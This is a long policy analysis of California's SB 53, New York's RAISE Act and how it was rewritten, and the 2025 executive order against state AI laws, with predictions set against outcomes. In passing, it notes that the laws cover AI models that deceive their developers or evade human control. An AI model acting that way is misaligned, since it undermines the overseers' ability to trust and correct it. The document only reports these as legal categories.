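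The group's second complaint was that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even after finding one in a model already in use. This is correct, but a company must apply any safeguards it has promised in its framework. The group anticipated this point, arguing that a company could promise "essentially nothing", or drop a promise by publishing a new version of the framework. The text of the law appears to allow both. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national standard, so it had reason to emphasize the gaps, but it still called the law "a good first step". It also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

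Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticised the law for requiring companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. It added that such a law "would not have prevented Chernobyl". Nobody can test that comparison, but events in 2026 could show whether outside experts would find a company's safeguards inadequate from the published documents, and whether anything would then happen.

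SB 53 fines companies for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failing to follow their own frameworks, not for deaths. San Francisco Public Press correctly calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. But a company that had done everything it promised would pay nothing under SB 53 after a disaster, though victims could still sue it under other laws. Tsalidis thought even a low fine was useful, because without one companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

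The same outlet made a more serious mistake about whistleblowers. SB 53 protects a safety employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists or that the company has broken the transparency rules, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The outlet reported that the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe, and a table in the article listed warnings before harm as "not protected". Wiener correctly told the outlet that employees could report a danger "before or after" it caused harm.

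The criticism of who qualifies was better founded. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, complained that the final text covered only certain people and certain kinds of threat. SB 53's special protections do not apply to contractors, who test many AI models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower definition as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets.

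### Expectations of modest benefits

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, predicting that without it, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete (Anthropic, 2025). With it, every large developer would have to disclose, so none could gain an advantage by withholding information. Anthropic already published most of what the bill required and stood to gain from a rule that bound its competitors. It still asked for more, including greater detail about safety tests and power for regulators to update the rules. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said the bill could go further.

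Brookings expected less direct change, since much of SB 53 put into law what major companies already claimed to do. It thought the larger effect might be cultural, if investors and customers came to expect safety documents from startups too. Transformer saw a possible benefit in court, where judges and juries could use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Wiener called the bill "very light touch" and argued that safety and innovation go together, because a disaster could provoke much harsher rules. Adam Billen of Encode said it showed that "state regulation doesn’t have to hinder AI progress", as Project Liberty (2025) reported. Woodside described transparency as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators target later laws better. This modest claim could prove wrong if the documents turned out too vague to be informative.

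Ball doubted that SB 53 would calm the public, since most people worried about things other than disclosures on biological weapons. He added that this "doesn’t mean the bill isn’t worth doing".

A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer posted online under the name tlevin, predicted that the ban on misleading statements would make companies say less about catastrophic risk, because silence is safer than a statement that a court might later call false. tlevin replied that companies must publish their risk assessments, so they cannot stay silent altogether. The reader answered that they could still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. Both points can be true, so a fair test has to look at what executives say voluntarily as well as at the required documents.

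### Expectations of harm

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He warned that "a California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" could leave the state "lagging behind other states or even countries". CEQA is a 1970 law on environmental reviews that, in OpenAI's view, made housing much harder to build. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

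Lehane was partly right about duplication, because the European code already required safety frameworks and model reports. But according to Transformer, the code did not require companies to publish them in full, which is SB 53's main purpose. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could also have satisfied California by signing the code, whether or not it kept its commitments. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

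The legislature accepted a small part of the idea by allowing for incident reporting under a federal standard, but a developer that chooses this and then fails to meet the standard breaks California's law. When Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI called it a path to harmonisation with the federal government, "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

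Meta set up a political fund in California in August 2025 to resist AI regulation, but after Newsom signed SB 53, the company called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups with some of the same companies as members, had asked Newsom to veto the bill.

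In a July letter, the Chamber of Progress had warned that uncertainty about what counted as a catastrophic risk "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad". It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was not in the draft before the committee. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought that the confidential reports on internal use, held by the state, might attract spies and criminals and so "unintentionally make us less safe".

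Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm a16z, said SB 53's biggest danger was the precedent it set, which would create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes that startups don't have the resources to navigate" (Industry Insider — California). The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, made the same prediction in *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). McCune also said that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups", although he acknowledged that some provisions took account of their needs. The claim about startups is hard to reconcile with the law's thresholds, which exempt most of them completely. The prediction about other states was more plausible. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that New York's bill was awaiting the governor's decision and that Michigan had proposals too.

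### What 2026 could confirm or refute

Few of these people said what would prove them wrong. The table turns their predictions into statements that events could contradict.

| Prediction | Made by | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state will catch only blatant violations or those that insiders report | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Transformer | Outsiders document a breach and the state does nothing | The attorney general acts on a lesser breach without an insider's help |
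| Companies can promise almost nothing | Americans for Responsible Innovation | A large developer publishes an empty framework or drops a major promise without consequences | Frameworks stay as demanding as in 2025, or become stricter |
| The law will stop competition from reducing disclosure | Anthropic | Large developers publish at least as much about new models as before | A large developer publishes less, or releases a model without a report |
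| Companies will talk less about catastrophic risk | A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* | Executives avoid the subject and cite legal advice | Executives speak about it as openly as before |
| AI development will leave California | Chamber of Progress | A frontier developer moves work away and gives SB 53 as a reason | Frontier developers stay and expand |
| The law will squeeze out startups | a16z | Startups abandon models because of its duties | No startup can point to a significant cost |
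| Other states will create conflicting regimes | a16z, American Innovators Network | Many states pass frontier laws with different duties | Few do, or their laws closely match California's |
| State rules will duplicate or conflict with federal ones | Lehane | Developers must do the same work twice, or cannot obey both | California accepts federal reports, or no federal rules exist |

A year without fines would not settle whether SB 53 is toothless, because it could mean that companies obeyed the law or that nobody noticed when they broke it. A public, well-documented breach would be much more informative, since the attorney general would have to act or visibly decline to. Evidence about incidents will take longer, because the state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. The summary will not name the companies.

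## New York's RAISE Act, from passage to rewriting

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, almost a month before Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to make developers publish their safety practices. The bill was stricter in most respects than the law California adopted that September. The New York bill banned the release of dangerous models and allowed fines of up to $30 million. In December, Governor Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature replace nearly all of its text with that of California's law.

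The bill's main sponsor was Alex Bores, a State Assembly member with a master's degree in machine learning who had worked for the data company Palantir. Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. Bores said that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House and were releasing models without public safety cards, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. All but one of the Democrats who voted supported the bill. Republicans voted for it 21 to 0 in the Senate and 24 to 22 in the Assembly, as Mowshowitz reported in *RTFB*.

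### The bill the legislature passed

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A smaller model trained on such a model's outputs, a process called distillation, also counted if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

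Unlike SB 53, the New York bill had no revenue test. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had no revenue but was thought to be training very large models. Such a company would have been subject to all of the bill's duties, though most applied only once it used or released a model for purposes other than development and testing.

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. But even with its distillation rule, the bill would not have covered a company that spent $6 million on a distilled model and nothing else on frontier models, because that company would not have been a large developer.

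Before using or releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, and show state officials a nearly complete one on request. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human involvement. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

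The bill then prohibited the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState and Transformer both described this ban as depending on the developer's own findings, but the text contained no such condition. A developer could have broken the rule by releasing such a model, whether it had ignored a bad test result or had not tested the model at all.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. As under SB 1047, an event such as the theft of model weights counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if it hurt nobody. Some critics thought the deadline would distract companies from dealing with the incident. Mowshowitz answered that a two-sentence report would satisfy the requirement, and that companies already report data breaches within 72 hours.

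The attorney general could seek a court order, or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, the bill allowed fines before any harm or imminent threat.

### How the audit disappeared

According to Newsio (2025), Bores sent a first draft to "all of the major developers" in August 2024 and a second that December, asking for edits each time. The version Gounardes introduced on 27 March 2025, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, listed any violations and signed a report, which the developer would have published with redactions. The bill required audits to follow "best practices" but did not define the term.

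The version of the bill that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June still included the audit. Legislators removed it from the next version, printed on 9 June, and passed the bill on 12 June. MultiState attributes the removal to concerns about what audits would cost developers and whether they would work. On 17 June, California's working group supported outside verification in its final report.

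The same amendment removed a less noticed rule requiring a protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Without that rule, even a volunteer auditor or a journalist might have struggled to identify a violation.

The bill also lost its whistleblower protections. Bores explained that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of that part of the bill.

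A few days earlier, legislators had replaced percentage-based fines with fixed ones. The March version set fines at 5% of a developer's total computing costs for frontier models, and 15% for repeat violations. The new fines of $10 million and $30 million were higher for a company that had spent $100 million but lower for any company that had spent more than $200 million, so the change helped the biggest developers most.

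### Would developers have left New York?

A common objection was that companies would not offer their most advanced models in the state, as TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers of open models, gave the most detailed version in a letter of 10 June. It expected frontier companies to limit their research and business in New York, and some developers to leave. It also expected providers of free models to bar New York companies from using them, forcing those companies to pay for alternatives or use worse models.

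A developer could in principle have avoided the law by withholding its models from New York, because the bill applied only to models developed, released or operating in the state. But the developer would have had to give up customers in one of the country's largest markets, including much of the country's banking industry. MultiState expected developers to comply instead, making New York's rules a de facto national standard.

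The Alliance had a stronger argument about open models, which was that their developers could not foresee or control what strangers would do with them. The bill partly addressed this. A developer was responsible for another person's harmful act only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was both foreseeable and preventable. The Alliance called these standards untested, although courts use similar ones in ordinary injury cases. Still, the bill's release ban raised the same problem for very capable open models as SB 1047's had.

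Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that also opposed SB 53, called the bill an "eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of the 9,000 would have had to do anything. Jack Clark of Anthropic also worried about "smaller companies", but Gounardes said this criticism "misses the mark" because he had written the bill to exclude them. The bill could still have covered a company with few employees, but only after the company had spent more than $100 million on computing.

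None of these predictions can be tested for the bill as passed, because Hochul and the legislature replaced it. The replacement does not take effect until January 2027, so predictions about companies leaving New York have not yet been tested for that version either.

Supporters expected the bill to add to California's law. In October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Transformer described the New York bill as building on it by covering companies with no revenue, requiring reasonable protections rather than a description of whatever the company did, and banning some releases. These additions depended on Hochul accepting the text.

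### What people expected Hochul to do

Besides signing or vetoing a bill, New York's governor can negotiate chapter amendments, which are changes the legislature agrees to pass in a separate bill after she signs the original. No law forces the legislature to pass them, but MultiState could find no case in which it had refused. The governor also decides in practice when a bill is sent to her, so MultiState warned in June that her decision on the RAISE Act might come as late as New Year's Eve.

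| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Traders on Manifold | 57% chance that the bill becomes law |
| June 2025 | o3-pro, an OpenAI model that Mowshowitz consulted | 65% chance of becoming law unchanged, 15% with chapter amendments |
| June 2025 | MultiState | Heavy lobbying and a long delay, with negotiated changes possible |
| October 2025 | Transformer's sources | Veto unlikely, signing by early January, risk of a weaker bill |

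The traders and the AI model were right that the bill would probably become law, but o3-pro gave only a 15% chance to what happened. That is close to the share of all bills that Hochul amends, which MultiState put at about one in seven, but this bill faced much more lobbying than a typical one. Transformer's sources were the most accurate, correctly predicting the outcome, the approximate date and the direction of the changes.

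Bores also had amendments in mind. He told Tech Brew (2025) in November that he felt good about the bill and that the governor was not limited to "a binary choice".

None of these forecasts included SB 53 as the replacement text. In June nobody could have predicted that, because California's bill did not yet require safety frameworks. The companies and start-ups that wanted RAISE changed came closest, since they had been urging Hochul to make it more like SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). But they were asking for this outcome, so their success is better evidence of influence than of foresight.

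### The December negotiations

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December, and she returned it the same day with all of its text crossed out and replaced by language copied almost word for word from SB 53. Axios learned that her version dropped the ban on dangerous releases and the detailed safety standards. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed that she wanted to remove key provisions the industry had opposed. A source told Transformer, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling".

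Hochul had until 20 December to decide. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December, during the negotiations.

Legislators accepted California's text as the basis but won back several stricter rules, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors announced on 19 December that Hochul had signed the bill. Hochul explained in her signing memo that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported.

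She signed the chapter amendment, S.8828, on 27 March 2026. The original bill was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or about 19 March. On a literal reading, the stricter original version was therefore in force for about a week, which was too short to test anything.

### What S.8828 changed

The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire June text and replaces it with a new article.

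The rewritten act follows California's definitions, so it drops the tests based on training cost and the rule on distilled models. It uses California's revenue threshold instead, which leaves a well-funded start-up with no revenue subject only to the lighter duties. The new definitions are broader than the old ones in two ways. They lower the mass-casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, and they include harm from a model that evades human control even if no weapon or crime is involved.

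The rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements also come from SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only its approach. A company that writes its framework to New York's standard should be able to publish the same document in both states.

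New York also copied California's list of critical safety incidents. This weakened the reporting rule considerably, because a theft of model weights now counts only if it leads to death or injury. As in California, developers must also report some cases of a model deceiving them, even if nobody has been harmed. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the change when it reported that developers must now file only after deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses.

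The reporting deadline is still 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fox News reported that Hochul's rewrite had extended it to 15 days, but the final text does not. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so the developer cannot wait until its investigation is finished to report it.

The largest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from models used internally. The summaries are due quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the law that it recommends.

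The office can also write rules, including additional requirements to report or publish safety information. This may matter more than any other difference from SB 53, because for most changes, California's officials can only make recommendations to their legislature. New York could therefore require more than California without passing another law, but it could not use this power to bring back the ban on dangerous releases.

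Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and three people who can answer official questions, and the company must renew it every two years. The companies also share the cost of running the office. A company that fails to file a statement, or to correct a false one, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

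The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the main rules and up to $3 million for each later one. These maximums are a tenth of those in the June bill, but California does not set a higher maximum for repeat violations. The amended text no longer mentions court orders to stop a violation, though it leaves other laws unchanged. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

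| Subject | Draft of March 2025 | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | No |
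| Report stolen weights before any injury | If the theft demonstrably raises risk | If the theft demonstrably raises risk | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

Supporters hoped that New York would add force to California's law, and it partly did. The deadline, the new office and the office's power to make rules all go further than SB 53, but the rewritten act kept none of the three advantages that Transformer listed in October.

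### Capitulation or a common standard?

Many supporters thought that Hochul had given in to the industry. Bores blamed "AI oligarchs", who he told Fox News "are trying very aggressively to try to buy statehouses". The campaign against the bill was large for a state measure. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, the start-up lobby backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York and spent over $100,000 on digital ads. The American Prospect reported that OpenAI and other technology companies had helped weaken the Californian text Hochul borrowed.

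Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, defended bringing the act into line with California's. A company that operates in both states can now use one set of definitions and one framework, and could spend the time it saves on safety work. Hochul's complaint about vague duties had some basis. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, had told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

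The case for a common standard explains some of the changes much better than others. Different definitions of a frontier model in two states would have created needless paperwork. But keeping the release ban would not have forced any company to write a second framework, and lower fines save nothing for a company that obeys the law. A common standard is therefore a weak explanation for dropping the ban and lowering the fines, both of which the industry wanted. The ban's vagueness is a better argument for dropping it, although Hochul could have asked for a clearer ban.

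The legislators had some bargaining power, so capitulation doesn't fully explain the outcome either. They used that power mainly on how the state would supervise developers. If the industry could have dictated the terms, it would hardly have asked for an office that it must pay for and that can demand more information.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores was running for Congress while Hochul considered his bill. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation of AI, announced in November 2025 that he would be its first target. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The committee began running ads in his district in the week when Hochul returned her edits, claiming that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs" and "fail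 to keep people safe".

The committee had spent about $8 million against Bores by the primary. If he lost, other politicians might conclude that sponsoring such a law could end a career. Bores said that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example".

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

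The result is poor evidence that Bores lost the nomination because he supported the RAISE Act, since Lasher had supported it too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) mentioned Lasher's co-sponsorship when it warned against treating the race as a simple victory for AI money.

Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and most of the local party establishment, while Bores relied more on unions, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026). Eight candidates ran, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. In a field like that, a four-point gap could have had many causes.

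The other side of the AI debate spent more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. Public First Action, a committee linked to Anthropic, spent about $11 million, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. The attacks also made him known nationally, which may have won him votes. Nobody can say how he would have done if neither committee had spent money on the race.

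The race showed that sponsoring a frontier AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, which could discourage other legislators even if the advertisements changed few votes. Researchers would have to compare many sponsors with similar candidates who had not sponsored such laws to learn whether sponsors lose more often. Fortune (2026) reported that AI committees had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections by late June, but New York's was the only one the two sides had fought over. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the RAISE Act, told the magazine it was "still pretty early" to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

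Even though Bores lost, the expectation that politicians who back such a law will lose office has therefore not yet been tested. In September 2026, after his defeat but still in the Assembly, he published an open letter with Gounardes and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, urging AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and Didech, 2026).

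## The executive order against state AI laws

After the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws through his own officials. A draft of his executive order leaked in November, and he signed the final version on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns seven tasks.

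| Task | Who must do it | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states | Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in June |
| Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late September |
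| Look for other grants to withhold | All agencies | None | No known case of withheld money |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | No list, so no deadline |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Draft a bill for Congress | White House advisers | None | Framework released in March 2026 |

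Much of the plan depended on the Commerce Department's list, which would have identified possible targets for lawsuits, determined which states lost broadband money, and started the FCC's 90-day period.

The leaked draft's passage on SB 53 dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, according to Bullock. The draft also accused supporters of such laws of using fear to shape regulation in their own interest. The White House cut the passage on SB 53, and the final order criticises only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

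The order also tells the drafters of the federal bill to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The drafters may exempt other topics, but the order does not mention frontier safety. The exemptions apply only to the bill, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law. Some conservative commentators thought such a suit unrealistic. Bullock replied that "child safety" is such a loose category that states could present many of the laws the White House disliked as child safety laws.

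### Lawsuits over interstate trade

The order suggests two grounds on which the task force could sue: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows any other ground the attorney general finds convincing.

The commerce argument came from the venture capital firm a16z, which made it in September 2025. It relied on the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The firm argued that bills such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to deliver their promised safety benefits. Bullock called this a policy judgment on which New York's legislature had already reached the opposite conclusion. The Supreme Court also noted in *Pike*, a case about packing cantaloupes, that it was not dealing with a safety law and that local safety regulation had long been accepted.

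Another objection in the order is that some state laws regulate "beyond State borders". The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it let stand California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, almost all of which lived in other states. A Texas developer that has to follow SB 53 is in much the same position as an Iowa pig farmer under that ban. But the justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply the *Pike* test, so a challenger could still ask a court to weigh SB 53's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits.

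That challenger would have trouble showing that SB 53 imposes a heavy burden, because its main duties apply only to large companies, most of which already published similar documents. The argument against the RAISE Act has also weakened since a16z made it, because Governor Hochul's rewrite removed the release ban and cut the fines.

The second ground requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and there were few federal regulations on AI. Bullock added that a company facing a costly state law could make this argument without waiting for the government. No company had yet done so against the best-known laws, so Bullock expected "slim pickings" for the task force.

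### Can a state make AI companies publish information?

SB 53 is probably more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than to a commerce clause challenge, because it mostly requires AI developers to publish information. The order directed the Commerce Department to list any state law that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information.

*The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, predicted that the task force would use the First Amendment against both Colorado's law and SB 53, arguing that a model's outputs are speech and that state rules about them restrict speech based on its content. Manatt described the administration's legal theories as "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application". The First Amendment theory fits SB 53 badly because the law does not dictate the content of a model's outputs.

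A stronger challenge would target what the law requires the company itself to say. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have readily let states require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. They are stricter when a state makes a company express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they define and handle material such as hate speech.

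SB 53 requires companies to disclose both plain facts, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, and judgments on a disputed subject, such as whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. A company could argue that California has no right to make it publish such a judgment. California could answer that the company chooses its own methods and reports its own conclusions.

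xAI's lawsuit over another Californian law, AB 2013, may help to settle the question. AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

The consequences for SB 53 would depend on why xAI won or lost. If the courts held that California cannot compel even a summary of training data, they would be unlikely to let it compel a risk assessment, which involves much more opinion. If xAI won on trade secrets, the ruling would matter less, because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. If California won, SB 53's factual disclosures would look safer, but the risk assessments would still be open to challenge.

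### Withholding federal money

The broadband threat covered "non-deployment" funds, the BEAD programme money that states would not spend on building networks. Bullock put these funds at more than $21 billion, or about $375 million each if divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the programme. A state could have avoided the last versions of the 2025 moratorium by turning down new money, but the order threatened money that Congress had already provided for the states.

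The order's weak point was that Congress had set a formula for distributing the broadband money and had not authorised officials to withhold it over unrelated policies. To link the funding to AI policy, the order required the notice to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband. Bullock found that hard to take seriously, because AI transparency rules have little effect on anyone building a broadband network.

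States also had a precedent from November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. The court held that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, which limits the conditions the government can attach to grants.

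But the broadband statute makes officials' decisions unusually hard to challenge in court. It exempts those decisions from the general law against arbitrary agency action, and in suits brought under the statute, a court can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around this by arguing that the officials had no power to act at all. Bullock thought the states had a decent chance but said that "no one knows for sure".

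The order's provision on other grants was broader and vaguer. The federal government gives states and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. The order directed agencies to assess whether they could refuse such grants to states that passed unwelcome AI laws, or make those states promise not to enforce the laws while the grant lasted. Bullock expected most grants to be safe, but thought a few statutes might give an agency enough freedom to refuse.

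### The two commissions

The FCC's disclosure standard was the tool aimed most directly at frontier laws. Bullock thought the "conflicting" state laws it was meant to override probably included SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The FCC would first have needed the legal power to adopt such a standard. Congress gave it authority over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of major importance. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports overriding state AI laws, as concluding that using the Communications Act for this purpose was "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

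The FTC's task had little to do with frontier safety. With Colorado's law in mind, the White House reasoned that a state cannot require a company's AI to give untruthful answers because federal law bans deceptive business practices. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used that ban to override a state's civil rights or consumer law, and noted that Colorado prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful. An inaccurate answer also does not deceive anyone if the company has properly explained how its system works. SB 53 does not require any model to change its answers, so even a successful FTC argument would not have affected it.

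### What people expected

Many forecasters distinguished the order's legal force from its political effect. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised headlines that said Trump had blocked state laws. Bullock predicted that the most often mentioned frontier laws would probably survive a commerce clause challenge, but said the task force might defeat some other law.

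Bullock thought the threat to funding could change what states did more than anything else in the order. Some states might decide not to pass AI laws if they could wait years for broadband money, even if they would eventually win in court. As with the moratorium, the pressure would be greatest on conservative states with large rural populations.

The administration was counting on that pressure, since the grant provisions make sense only if some states would give up a law to keep their funding. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), published the day Trump signed the order, reported that California state officials were worried about the threat and that California had passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other state.

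People also tried to predict which laws the Commerce Department would list. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, from the law firm Baker Botts, named SB 53, AB 2013 and the RAISE Act as possibilities. A source quoted by S&P Global thought Colorado's law and an Illinois law on biometric privacy were among the most likely targets. S&P Global also reported on a letter in which Representatives Evans and Langworthy argued for listing the RAISE Act because its reach made New York a "de facto national regulator".

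### The missing list

In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its broadband notice. No list had become public by early December, so nobody outside the government knows whether it would have included SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Bullock's estimate that the administration would "probably" target SB 53 has therefore not come true so far, but it had no end date. The predictions about the list also remain untested.

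In June, the head of the agency that runs the broadband programme promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 29 September, states were still waiting to use up to $21 billion of the programme's money, Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported. The notice linking the money to AI laws had not appeared either.

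The delay affected states whether or not they regulated AI, so it does not show that the administration withheld money because of AI laws. Republican senators whose states were waiting, including Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, joined Democrats in asking for answers. Officials were also starting to use up the money they could threaten to withhold. Some of the $21 billion would go to connecting homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026).

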